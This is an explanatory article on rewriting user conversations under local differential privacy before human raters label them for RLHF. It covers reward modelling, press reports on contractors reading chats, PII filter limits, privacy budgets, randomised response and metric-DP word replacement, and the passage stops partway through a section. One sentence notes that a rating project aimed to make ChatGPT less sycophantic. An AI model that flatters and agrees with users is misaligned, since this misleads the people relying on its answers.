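# Local differential privacy for user conversations sent to human raters: what it protects and what it does to the reward signal

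## Human raters and the user conversations they label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to train a chatbot on people's opinions of its replies. Companies pay raters, often contractors, to read conversations and judge the replies, and many of those conversations come from real users. This gives users a better chatbot but exposes what they wrote to strangers. A program could limit that exposure by randomly rewriting each conversation before anyone reads it, under a guarantee called local differential privacy, which caps how much the rewritten text can depend on the original. This is worth doing only if raters learn much less about the user and can still tell which reply served the user better.

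### From a prompt to a reward signal

When a user types a prompt, the company keeps it. The company's model writes two replies, A and B, and a human rater reads the conversation and picks the better reply. The record of that choice is a preference label. The company uses many of these labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score for how much people would like that reply. In another round of training, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

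Raters don't need to read anything in that last stage. The chatbot learns about people's preferences only through the scores, which come from the labels. The reward signal is the information that the labels carry into the reward model.

Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, regard real user prompts as necessary for this purpose, although companies could in principle write their own. They take the same view of supervised fine-tuning, a companion method in which people write example answers for the chatbot to imitate. Both methods show users' text to workers.

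Fitting the reward model takes a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 0.7. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that about three in four raters will pick A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.8 and 100.7 would give the same probability, and equal scores give 0.5.

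Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising −ln P for each label, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.75, the penalty is −ln 0.75, about 0.29, when the rater picks A, and −ln 0.25, about 1.39, when the rater picks B. The correction to the score difference is proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so the label that contradicts the current scores moves them three times as far as the label that agrees. The larger correction is useful when the rater has noticed something the model had wrong, but it does damage when the rater picked B only because a program had scrambled the prompt.

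### Who reads the conversations

The most detailed recent account of this work is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media based on leaked internal documents and real prompts. It reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read what ChatGPT users type, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and critique the replies. Part of the aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and to stop it from presenting itself as a person. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach them, but acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed that it also uses human review.

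According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers check whether a reply answers the prompt and look for faults such as condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". They reportedly earn more than $50 an hour. One reviewer complained that the instructions keep changing and often conflict, so the labels from such a project probably contain a fair amount of noise even before the conversations are rewritten for privacy.

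Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can see a summary of the user's "memories", the facts ChatGPT has stored from earlier sessions, above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where in the world they may live. Rewriting the prompt but leaving this summary in place would therefore protect very little. Constantin also reports that Anthropic's review covers users who switch the relevant setting on, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers first.

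Meta's contractors had described similar exposure a year earlier. In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, Smith (2025) summarised for Fortune a Business Insider report based on four workers whom Meta hired through Alignerr and Outlier. Users had given Meta's chatbot their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and sent it selfies and explicit photos. The workers said that unredacted personal data appeared more often on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies. Four people cannot establish how common this is, but Meta did not deny the exposure. A spokesperson said that contractors on personalisation projects may access some personal information, and that the company deliberately limits what they see and instructs them on how to handle it.

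In February 2026, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the published policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers reserve the right to have humans read conversations, but only Gemini warns users of this in the interface. On at least two of the services, a single click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's opt-out for the entire conversation. The comparison relies on what the companies publish, and their actual practices may differ.

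*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and 47% said they discuss health with ChatGPT. Each respondent also judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their conversations. They found sharing more acceptable when they were asked for consent, when the conversations were anonymised, and when personal information was removed. Who received the conversations and for what purpose had no detectable effect. If this holds more widely, changing what raters see will reassure users more than telling them that the raters are trustworthy.

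The safeguards in all these accounts are hidden usernames, automatic filters and access rules. None of them reports the use of differential privacy.

European law would probably still require a company to tell users who will receive their conversations, even if the conversations are rewritten first. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. The case concerned an EU body, but the law firm Clifford Chance notes in *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation, which binds companies, has identical transparency duties.

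### Why removing names is not enough

Filters of this kind look mainly for identifiers, such as names or phone numbers, that point to a person by themselves. Yu and colleagues measured how much personal information remained in a cleaned public dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. Its publishers had already tried to remove every conversation containing personally identifiable information. After Yu and colleagues dropped duplicates and very short prompts, 12,472 prompts remained. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to flag passages in six categories: full names, unique identifiers such as email addresses, specific locations, organisations, job titles and specific times. It flagged more than 6,000 passages, and over a fifth of the prompts contained at least one.

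GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged many passages, such as those containing the names of characters in novels. The researchers checked 150 flagged passages from each category by hand. The share that was sensitive ranged from 20.7% for full names to 41.3% for job titles. At those rates, 6,000 flagged passages would include roughly 1,200 to 2,500 sensitive ones. This is likely an undercount, because it leaves out whatever GPT-3.5 missed and because none of the six categories covers health. People who visit a site to compare models also probably confide less than people talking to their own assistant.

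An invented message shows what such categories leave out:

> I'm a night nurse in Leeds and was diagnosed with epilepsy last week. How do I tell my manager without losing my shifts?

Suppose the chatbot produces two replies. Reply A gives advice specific to epilepsy and night work. It explains that lost sleep can bring on seizures and suggests how to ask for a different rota. Reply B offers general encouragement. It tells the user to be honest and stay calm, and says that a good manager will understand.

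From the 23 words of the message a rater learns:

- the user's occupation and shift pattern
- the city where the user works
- a medical diagnosis, and when the user received it
- that the manager does not know yet
- that the user is afraid of losing work over it

The message contains no name, phone number or email address. According to Constantin, OpenAI's Privacy Filter strips personal information from prompts before the Project Lily reviewers see them. At least in its released version, the filter would leave most of this message unchanged. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) lists eight labels: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None covers an illness or an occupation. The filter might mask "Leeds", since the card's evaluation counts cities as addresses. It would probably keep "last week", since the date label is for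 dates that identify a person. The rater would then read about a night nurse in an undisclosed place who learned of their epilepsy last week.

OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of the filter internally, and its labels may differ from those of the released version. The released version found 98% of the identifiers in a synthetic benchmark after the benchmark's errors were corrected. That is a good score, but it covers only identifiers, and the nurse's diagnosis is not an identifier. OpenAI lists short texts among the filter's weak points and does not present the filter as an anonymisation tool.

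A combination of details can identify someone even when no single detail does. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Leeds has 5,000 nurses, a quarter of them work nights, and one adult in 2,000 is newly diagnosed with epilepsy each year. The expected number of night nurses in the city diagnosed in a given week is 5,000 × 0.25 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 52, or about 0.012, so if there is one such nurse, there is almost certainly no second. A rater on another continent could do little with these details, but a rater with a cousin on the same ward might know at once who wrote the message. Yu and colleagues note that text with no recognisable identifier can still reveal a user to someone with side information. Masking the city would help the nurse a good deal, unless the location also appears in the memory summary above the prompt.

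A stricter filter could also mask the illness and the job, but the rater needs those words. Someone who reads the original text will very likely pick reply A, because it answers a person who has epilepsy and works nights. With those details masked, A looks like presumptuous guesswork, while B suits almost anyone. The rater may well choose B, which would push the reward model towards vague encouragement and away from useful advice. In the model card, OpenAI similarly cautions that excess redaction in medical and other sensitive settings can remove context that reviewers need. Reply A also repeats the diagnosis, so a company that hides the prompt has to do something about the replies too.

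### Whose privacy, and from whom

Researchers use the word "private" for several protections in this kind of training, and a method that provides one may provide none of the others.

Some methods protect the rater's privacy. A preference label records the rater's opinion, which may reveal something about them if the question is political or religious. A company can flip each label with a known probability before storing it, so that no single record shows for certain what the rater thought. This doesn't hide the user's message from the rater, who still reads it in full.

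Other methods stop the trained model from repeating its training data. Yu and colleagues demonstrated the danger by planting six prompts with fake phone numbers or addresses in a model's training data, two of them once, two ten times and two a hundred times. When given the words that came before each fake detail, the model with ordinary training reproduced all four details it had seen ten or more times. Models trained with differential privacy reproduced none. This protects the nurse's message from the chatbot's future users, but not from the rater, who has already read it. Yu and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier work that used differential privacy when aligning small language models, because the guarantee covered only the finished model.

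The separate aim considered here is to hide the user's text from the rater, so any protection has to act before the rater sees it. In 2024, Yu and colleagues believed they were the first to discuss the privacy risk of the labelling step. They proposed showing raters synthetic prompts written by a model trained on real ones. Rewriting each message stays closer to what the user wrote. Each rewritten text still comes from one conversation, so the guarantee has to hold for that message alone and cannot rely on mixing it with other people's messages.

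## What local differential privacy promises about one message

Local differential privacy is a condition on the program that rewrites the conversation. The program has to be random, so that the same message can come out differently each time. Write M(x) for the text it produces from a message x. The program satisfies ε-local differential privacy, or ε-LDP, if for every two messages x and y that anyone could write, and every rewritten text z,

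Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) = z]

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, so the rewritten text contains no information about the message. At ε = 1 one can be at most 2.72 times the other. Dwork and Roth (2013) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that differential privacy is a definition, not an algorithm. Many algorithms can meet it at the same ε, and some give much more accurate results than others.

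### Any two texts are neighbours

Every form of differential privacy specifies which inputs, called neighbours, the program must make hard to tell apart. For a database, neighbours are two versions that differ in one person's record. For LDP on text, any two texts are neighbours, as Igamberdiev and Habernal (2023) stress in *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy*. The nurse's message has to be hard to tell from the same message with "diabetes" in place of "epilepsy", and equally hard to tell from a request for a sourdough recipe. Even for texts of only 20 words and a vocabulary of 1,000, Igamberdiev and Habernal count 10^60 possible texts, all neighbours of one another.

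The strict definition of local differential privacy is stricter than most users would ask for. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (Hu, Habernal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I will arrive at 2:00 pm". A user might well want to hide whether the time was two or four, but the definition also covers "100:00 pm", which is not a real time.

The strictness makes the rewritten text less useful to the rater, and a short calculation gives the least it can cost. Suppose messages fall into 1,000 topics, and the company wants every rewritten text to stay recognisably on its topic with probability p. The sourdough message must then come out as a text about illness at work with probability at least p/e^ε, and likewise for each of the other 998 wrong topics. These probabilities cannot add up to more than one:

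p + 999 · p/e^ε ≤ 1, so p ≤ e^ε/(e^ε + 999)

At ε = 1, the rewritten text can stay on topic at most 0.27% of the time, and at ε = 5, at most about 13%. Reaching 50% requires an ε of 6.9. A better language model can't raise these limits, because they follow from the definition of local differential privacy alone.

### The allowance δ

Some rewriting programs meet only a weaker condition, (ε, δ)-LDP, which adds a small allowance δ. For every two messages x and y and every set S of rewritten texts,

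Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

The condition has to cover sets of outputs. A program could print the nurse's message unchanged, followed by a random 12-digit number. Each single output would have a probability of 10^−12, far below a typical δ, so the program would pass a test on single outputs. It fails when the test covers sets, because the set of all outputs that begin with the nurse's message has probability one.

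Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* that a program that keeps within the ε limit with probability 1 − δ satisfies the weaker (ε, δ) condition, but a program can satisfy that condition without keeping within the limit with that probability. It is therefore wrong to describe δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails, as people often do. In their example, a manager thinks it 50% likely that an employee gave a negative answer in a survey, then sees totals released with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−7. They can prove that the manager's new estimate will lie between 48% and 52% with a probability of at least 99%, well below the 99.99999% given by 1 − δ.

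*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) showed that both versions limit what an observer can infer, whatever the observer knew beforehand. But δ has to be very small, because the weaker version allows a program that shows the original message with probability δ and a blank page otherwise. If such a program handled a million messages with δ = 10^−5, a value Igamberdiev and Habernal use, about ten would reach raters word for word.

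### How certain a rater can become

The definition compares probabilities of outputs, whereas the nurse cares about what a rater will believe. Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose a rater sees the rewritten text z and wonders whether the original was x or y:

Pr[x | z] / Pr[y | z] = (Pr[M(x) = z] / Pr[M(y) = z]) × (Pr[x] / Pr[y])

The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds the rater would have given before reading anything. The first fraction on the right is at most e^ε, by the definition of ε-LDP. So the odds after reading are at most e^ε times the odds before. The privacy researcher Ted derives this form of the guarantee for databases in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*.

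A rater is more likely to wonder about a fact, such as whether the writer has epilepsy, than about an exact wording. Many possible messages are consistent with the fact and many are not. Since every message in one group is within a factor e^ε of every message in the other, the same limit holds for the groups as wholes, as *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) works out. In terms of probability, a rater who starts at p can end no higher than

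p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−ε))

and no lower than the same expression with e^ε in place of e^(−ε). Kazan and colleagues, who study whether a given person's record is in a database, also prove the converse. A program that keeps every observer within these limits, whatever p they start from, satisfies ε-differential privacy.

The table gives the highest certainty a rater can reach from three starting probabilities. The last column is for a rare fact, such as a new epilepsy diagnosis, to which the rater would have given a probability of one in 2,000.

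| ε | Largest rise in the odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 10.9% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 23% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 69% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 94% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 99.96% | 92% |

At ε = 1 the protection is substantial for all three. At ε = 10 a rater could go from barely considering epilepsy to being fairly sure of it. How much of a rise to accept is a matter of judgement. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) proposes that an agency choose ε by deciding how large an increase in the odds it would tolerate. Under the bound above, a doubling gives ε = ln 2, or about 0.69, and a fivefold rise gives only 1.61.

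Research on rewriting text often uses much larger budgets. Igamberdiev and Habernal tested their method with budgets from 10 to 2,500, and they call the bound at 250 very weak. At ε = 1,000, the factor e^ε is about 10^434. With their 10^60 possible texts, a program can satisfy LDP at this budget even if it shows the rater the original message unchanged except about once in 10^374 messages, when it picks another text at random. An ε of 1,000 therefore does not by itself guarantee the nurse any practical privacy.

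The actual leakage may still be small. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, measured almost no leakage from two programs with a stated ε of 1,000. The budget is an upper limit on leakage, and a program may also discard information in ways that the proof does not count. The evidence for the nurse's privacy is then that particular attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed.

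### Randomised response, from coins to words

The simplest program that meets the definition is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, before the definition existed, for surveys with embarrassing questions. In the version Ted describes, a researcher asks people whether they took illegal drugs in the past week. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user therefore answers "yes" with probability 0.75, and anyone else with probability 0.25. The ratio is three, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

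The researcher can still estimate how many people take drugs. If 400 of 1,000 people answer "yes", about 500 of the answers were random, and about 250 of those were "yes". Subtracting them leaves about 150 "yes" answers among the 500 truthful ones, or 30%. The randomness largely averages out over many answers, but not in the single message a rater has to make sense of.

For a choice among k words instead of two answers, Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage (2016), in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy*, analyse the natural extension. The program keeps the true word with probability

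e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other words, each with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). Any given output word is then exactly e^ε times as likely when it is the true word as when it is not. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and the nurse's 23-word message, the results are as follows.

| ε per word | Chance of keeping a word | Words kept out of 23, on average | ε for the whole message |
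|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.001 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.07 | 115 |
| 10 | 31% | 7 | 230 |
| 10.8 | 50% | 11.5 | 249 |
| 15 | 98.5% | 22.7 | 345 |

At a per-word budget of 1, the rater sees 23 random words from the dictionary. To keep half of the words, the company needs a budget of ln 49,999, or about 10.82, per word. The total for the message is then 249, roughly the level that Igamberdiev and Habernal call very weak. If the company instead divides a whole-message budget of 1 equally among the words, each word gets 0.043, and about one message in 2,000 would keep a single true word in its place.

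Kairouz and colleagues describe truth-telling half the time as an intuitively reasonable form of plausible deniability, but it gives weaker deniability for words in a sentence. Suppose "epilepsy" appears after "diagnosed with", and the rater had thought 100 illnesses equally likely there. If the writer has epilepsy, the program shows that word with probability one half. If the writer has one of the other illnesses, the program shows "epilepsy" with a probability of only about one in 100,000. The rater can therefore be 99.8% sure that the word is genuine. When the program replaces the word, the replacement will probably be an unrelated one such as "tractor", which the rater can discard as noise. So the nurse's diagnosis has about an even chance of staying hidden, but if it is shown, the nurse can hardly deny it.

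### Adding up the budget

The last column of that table relies on basic composition, the rule that privacy budgets add up. The program makes a separate random choice for each word, so the probability of a whole rewritten text is the product of the probabilities of its words. Between any two messages, each of the 23 word probabilities changes by at most a factor of e^ε, so their product changes by at most a factor of e^(23ε). When each part also has an allowance δ, the δs add up too.

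Randomised response can reach the total limit exactly. If two messages differ in all 23 words and the program happens to reproduce one of them, that output is e^249 times as likely to be produced from that message as from the other. If the messages differ only in "epilepsy" and "diabetes", the ratio is at most e^10.8. Metric differential privacy is a relaxation that builds on this difference by letting the limit grow with the distance between two texts.

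There is a more economical rule, advanced composition, for many small budgets. As stated by Kazan and colleagues, n parts with a budget of ε each have a total of at most

nε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2n ln(1/δ))

in exchange for accepting an allowance δ. For a 300-word message at 0.1 per word and δ = 10^−5, this gives about 11.5 instead of 30. For the nurse's 23 words at 0.1 it gives 2.5, slightly worse than the plain sum of 2.3. At 10.8 per word the formula gives more than 12 million, so it is no help at the budgets where words survive.

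Word-by-word rewriting also leaves the number of words unchanged, so it does not meet the strict definition. A ten-word message can never produce a 23-word output, so the ratio of probabilities has no limit. The budget of 249 therefore holds only among messages of 23 words. A company that wants the full guarantee has to cut or pad every message to the same length before rewriting it.

Because budgets add up, a stated ε means little unless the reader knows whether it applies to a character, a word or a document. Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, apply randomised response to each character from a set of 94 printable characters, and recommend a budget between 4 and 6 per character. The nurse's message has 98 characters without the spaces, so its total would be between 392 and 588. In *The Double-edged Sword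 of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025), a budget of 0.1 per word becomes a document budget of 7 for emails of about 77 words, and a budget of 20 per word becomes about 6,100 for texts of about 305 words. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) therefore treats word-level methods as comparable only when their document budgets are equal.

The whole-message figure is also the relevant one for the nurse, because each word in a message can reveal something about the others. Batan Arachchige and colleagues repeat an example about a family of ten in which either everyone is susceptible to a disease or nobody is. If all ten answer by the coin-flip method, each answer can multiply the odds that the family is susceptible by three, and ten answers together can multiply them by 3^10, or 59,049. Similarly, "night", "nurse" and "shifts" all point to the writer's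 job, so hiding each word moderately well may not hide the job.

### What the company can do with a rewritten text

Anyone can process the rewritten text further without weakening the guarantee, as long as they don't use the original message. This property, called post-processing, follows from the definition, because a calculation that uses only the rewritten text can't reveal more about the message than that text already does. The company can therefore correct the text's grammar or ask a language model to make it fluent. The e^ε limit holds however skilled the reader is, so it still applies if the rater searches the web for phrases from the text or keeps it until better tools exist.

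The condition about the original is easy to violate by accident. A company might generate ten rewritings and send out whichever is closest to what the user wrote. That choice uses the original again, so the stated ε no longer holds. The two replies raise the same problem if the chatbot writes them from the original. They then need their own protection and privacy budget, as does any summary of the user's stored "memories". Replies written from the rewritten text count as post-processing and use no additional privacy budget.

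The guarantee also covers a rater's preference label if the rater saw only protected material. But if the company trains its reward model on that label paired with the original prompt, the model learns from unprotected text and may memorise it.

Companies may want several people to judge the same conversation, since raters disagree. If all of them see one stored rewriting, the guarantee stays at ε however many raters there are, because copying a text is post-processing. Giving each rater a fresh rewriting weakens the guarantee, because the ε values add up. If three raters each receive their own version of the nurse's message at ε = 10.8 per word, the total is 249 for each version and 747 for all three. If the raters compare versions, about half of the original words will appear in at least two of them. Two versions almost never share a wrong word in the same place, so the raters can be nearly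 sure that matching words are original.

The ε values of several messages from one user also add up. At ε = 1, one message can raise a rater's confidence in a fact about the user from 50% to 73%, two messages that bear on the same fact can raise it to 88%, and five to 99.3%. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a reference page on differential privacy, uses taxi trips to show the difference between protecting each record and protecting a person. A guarantee for each trip hides whether a particular trip took place but may reveal roughly how often the passenger travels, while a guarantee for the person hides whether they took any trips at all. Applying LDP to each message gives the first, weaker kind of guarantee.

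Igamberdiev and Habernal mention two ways to handle a user with k documents. The company can count a total budget of kε, or it can join the documents into one and rewrite that with a single budget of ε. Joining them keeps the total down but leaves less of the budget for each word. A company with many millions of users can more simply send raters at most one conversation per person.

### Who is trusted

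"Local" usually describes where the noise is added. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that in the local model each person adds noise to their own data before sending it, so nobody else ever holds the original. Even if someone hacks the collector's server, they find only noisy data.

Human rating of chatbot conversations rarely fits this description. The company needs the original message to write a useful reply, and usually keeps it. It would run the rewriting program on its own servers just before a conversation goes to a rater. This still meets the mathematical definition of LDP, because the program randomises each message separately and the inequality holds for each one. But the nurse has to trust the company to run the program correctly, and is protected from the rater but not from the company, its other employees, or a hacker who reaches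 the stored conversations.

Rewriting on the user's own device would remove that dependence. Batan Arachchige and colleagues propose this, for example through a browser plugin that rewrites each prompt before it leaves the computer. But the chatbot then has to answer the rewritten prompt, so the user gets a worse reply. The device could instead send the original for the chatbot and a rewritten copy for the raters. This would protect the user from the company only if the company deleted the original, which the user would have to trust it to do.

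If users trust the company anyway, it can use central differential privacy, computing a result from many people's original records and adding noise once, to that result. This is much more accurate. In the survey of 1,000 people, the coin-flip method estimates the number of drug users with a standard error of about 27. A trusted researcher who counted truthful answers and added noise for the same ε would have a standard error of about 1.3. With a million people, the coin-flip method's standard error rises to about 870, while the researcher's stays at about 1.3. *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* (Steinke, 2020) says the local guarantee comes with a large loss of statistical utility or much more computation. NIST considers the local model useful only for questions with a very strong signal, and gives Apple's estimates of the most popular emojis as an example.

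Even more accuracy is lost when there are many possible answers. Kairouz and colleagues show that, for a privacy budget ε of at most 1 and k possible answers, even the best local method makes n records only about as informative as nε²/k records collected without privacy protection. With 50,000 possible words and ε = 1, a million records would be as informative as about 20.

Even a trusted company can't use central differential privacy to show a rater one particular message. The central guarantee limits how much one person's record can affect the result, and here that record is the whole result. To hide the message as well as the guarantee requires, the company would have to meet the local condition. It can instead give up the link between what the rater reads and any one user, as Yu and colleagues did with synthetic prompts from a generator trained under central differential privacy.

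### What a rater may still learn

LDP limits how much a rater learns from the rewritten text, but it doesn't protect against what the rater already knows. Suppose a rater has a cousin on the nurse's ward and is already 90% sure that a colleague there has epilepsy. At ε = 1, the rewritten message could raise that to 96%.

The guarantee also does not cover what a rater learns about people in general. Dwork and Roth describe a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who reads the study may raise a smoker's premiums, whether or not the smoker took part. In their view this does not violate the smoker's privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's record. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed a stricter goal, that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential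 Privacy* that a formal version of this goal cannot be met in general, and that a database can harm the privacy of even someone who is not in it.

A rater who reads thousands of conversations may notice that night workers often hide an illness from their managers. The rater may then suspect a neighbour who works nights of doing the same, even if the neighbour has never used a chatbot.

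## Metric differential privacy and word-by-word replacement

Metric differential privacy relaxes the rule that any two texts are neighbours. It makes similar texts harder to tell apart than different ones, so a rater might learn that the nurse is ill without learning what the illness is. According to *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, it has become the main definition of privacy for methods that replace text word by word.

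### A limit that depends on distance

A program M satisfies metric differential privacy if, for every two inputs x and y and every output z,

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, y)) · Pr[M(y) = z]

Here d is a metric, meaning a distance that is zero only between identical inputs, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the total distance through a third input. If d equals 1 for every pair of different inputs, the condition is ordinary ε-LDP.

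*The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) traces the definition to a 2013 paper by Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, who argued that how hard a program makes it to tell two inputs apart should sometimes depend on the inputs. The early applications were to location, where people often mind revealing their street much more than their city. With distance in kilometres and ε = 1, the probability of any given output can differ by at most a factor of 2.7 between two addresses one kilometre apart, and 22,026 between addresses ten kilometres apart.

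Suppose a map of words put "migraine" at distance 1 from "epilepsy" and "promotion" at distance 8. At ε = 1, a rater who initially thought "epilepsy" and "migraine" equally likely could become at most 73% sure of either. With "epilepsy" and "promotion", the rater could become up to 99.97% sure. This is roughly what a company would want, because the rater needs to know that the message concerns an illness, but the distances in real maps of words suit this purpose much less well.

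### How the program replaces "epilepsy"

The best-known program of this kind comes from Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*. Later papers call it MADLIB or the multivariate Laplace mechanism. It uses a word embedding, a public table that gives each word a position in a space of n dimensions, typically 50 to 300. For each word w in a message, the program does the following:

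1. It looks up the word's position, φ(w).
2. It draws a random noise vector η, with probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖η‖), and adds it to φ(w). Here ‖η‖ is the length of the vector.
3. It outputs the word whose position is nearest to the noisy point.

The program draws the noise by picking a direction uniformly at random and a length from a Gamma distribution with mean n/ε and standard deviation √n/ε. Very short noise vectors are rare even though the density is highest at zero, because the amount of space at distance r grows as r^(n−1). With n = 300 and ε = 10, nearly all noise vectors have a length close to 30.

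The noise is long compared with the gaps between words. Measurements in *dχ-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) imply that in a 300-dimensional version of GloVe, a widely used embedding, the average word is about 5.8 from its nearest neighbour. But the noise points in a random direction, and in 300 dimensions very little of it points towards any particular word. The component in that word's direction has a standard deviation of √(n+1)/ε, or about 1.7. The noisy version of "epilepsy" is nearer to "migraine" than to "epilepsy" only if the component towards "migraine" exceeds half the distance between the two words.

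Suppose, with invented distances on the scale of that embedding, that "epilepsy" is 6 from "migraine", 7 from "diabetes" and 10 from "promotion". At ε = 10, the noise moves the vector closer to "migraine" than to "epilepsy" about 4% of the time. The figure is about 2% for "diabetes" and 0.2% for "promotion". Nearer words have the better chance, as intended, but the program picks the nearest word from GloVe's entire vocabulary of 400,000 words.

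### The limit for a whole message

The proof for one word takes a few lines. For any noisy point v, the distance from v to φ(w′) is at most the distance from v to φ(w) plus the distance between the two words. It follows that

exp(−ε‖v − φ(w)‖) ≤ exp(ε‖φ(w) − φ(w′)‖) · exp(−ε‖v − φ(w′)‖)

Each output word corresponds to a region of points that are nearer to it than to any other word. Adding up both sides over that region gives the metric condition for a single word. Since the program draws fresh noise for every word, the probabilities multiply and the exponents add. For two messages x and y of the same length, the limit is e^(ε·d(x, y)) with

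d(x, y) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(y₁)‖ + ‖φ(x₂) − φ(y₂)‖ + …

The privacy loss between two messages is therefore at most ε times the sum of the word distances. If the nurse's message differs from another only in saying "epilepsy" instead of "migraine", the sum is 6. If all 23 words differ, by 8 on average, the sum is 184. A longer message about epilepsy would probably also mention seizures and a neurologist, and each such word would add to the distance from the corresponding message about migraine.

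The table compares this limit with how often the program leaves a word unchanged. In *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric*, Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) ran the program 100 times on each of 28,596 words, using 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings. The middle columns use the invented distances of 6 and 10.

| ε | Largest rise in the odds, "epilepsy" against "migraine" | Largest rise, "epilepsy" against "promotion" | Words returned unchanged (Xu and colleagues) |
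|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | not measured |
| 1 | 403 times | 22,026 times | 0.2% |
| 5 | about 10^13 times | about 5 × 10^21 times | 24% |
| 10 | about 10^26 times | about 3 × 10^43 times | 65% |

No row in the table gives the company both strong privacy and usable text. At ε = 0.1 both pairs are well hidden, but the output is close to random. When ε is high enough for a quarter of the words to survive, the guarantee is too weak to be useful, even between two illnesses. The contrast between near and far pairs is also weak, because "promotion" is less than twice as far from "epilepsy" as "migraine" is.

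Feyisetan and colleagues state that their ε cannot be compared with the ε of ordinary LDP, that its meaning changes with the embedding, and that they claim no guarantee in the classical sense. They designed the program for users who each contribute a single word.

They suggest choosing ε by measuring how often a word comes out unchanged and how many different words it turns into. With 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings and ε = 5, every word they tested produced at least 300 different outputs in 1,000 runs, and none came out unchanged more than 500 times. But as with randomised response, even if a word comes out unchanged only half the time, a rater who sees it can still be almost certain that the user wrote it.

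### Near in the embedding, different for the user

Even a strong metric guarantee would protect the nurse only if distance in the embedding matched what the nurse wants to hide. That distance measures how similarly words are used, because embeddings are learned from which words occur together. Arnold, Yesilbas and Weinzierl (2023) note in *Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax* that words from a common context get similar positions whatever their role in the sentence.

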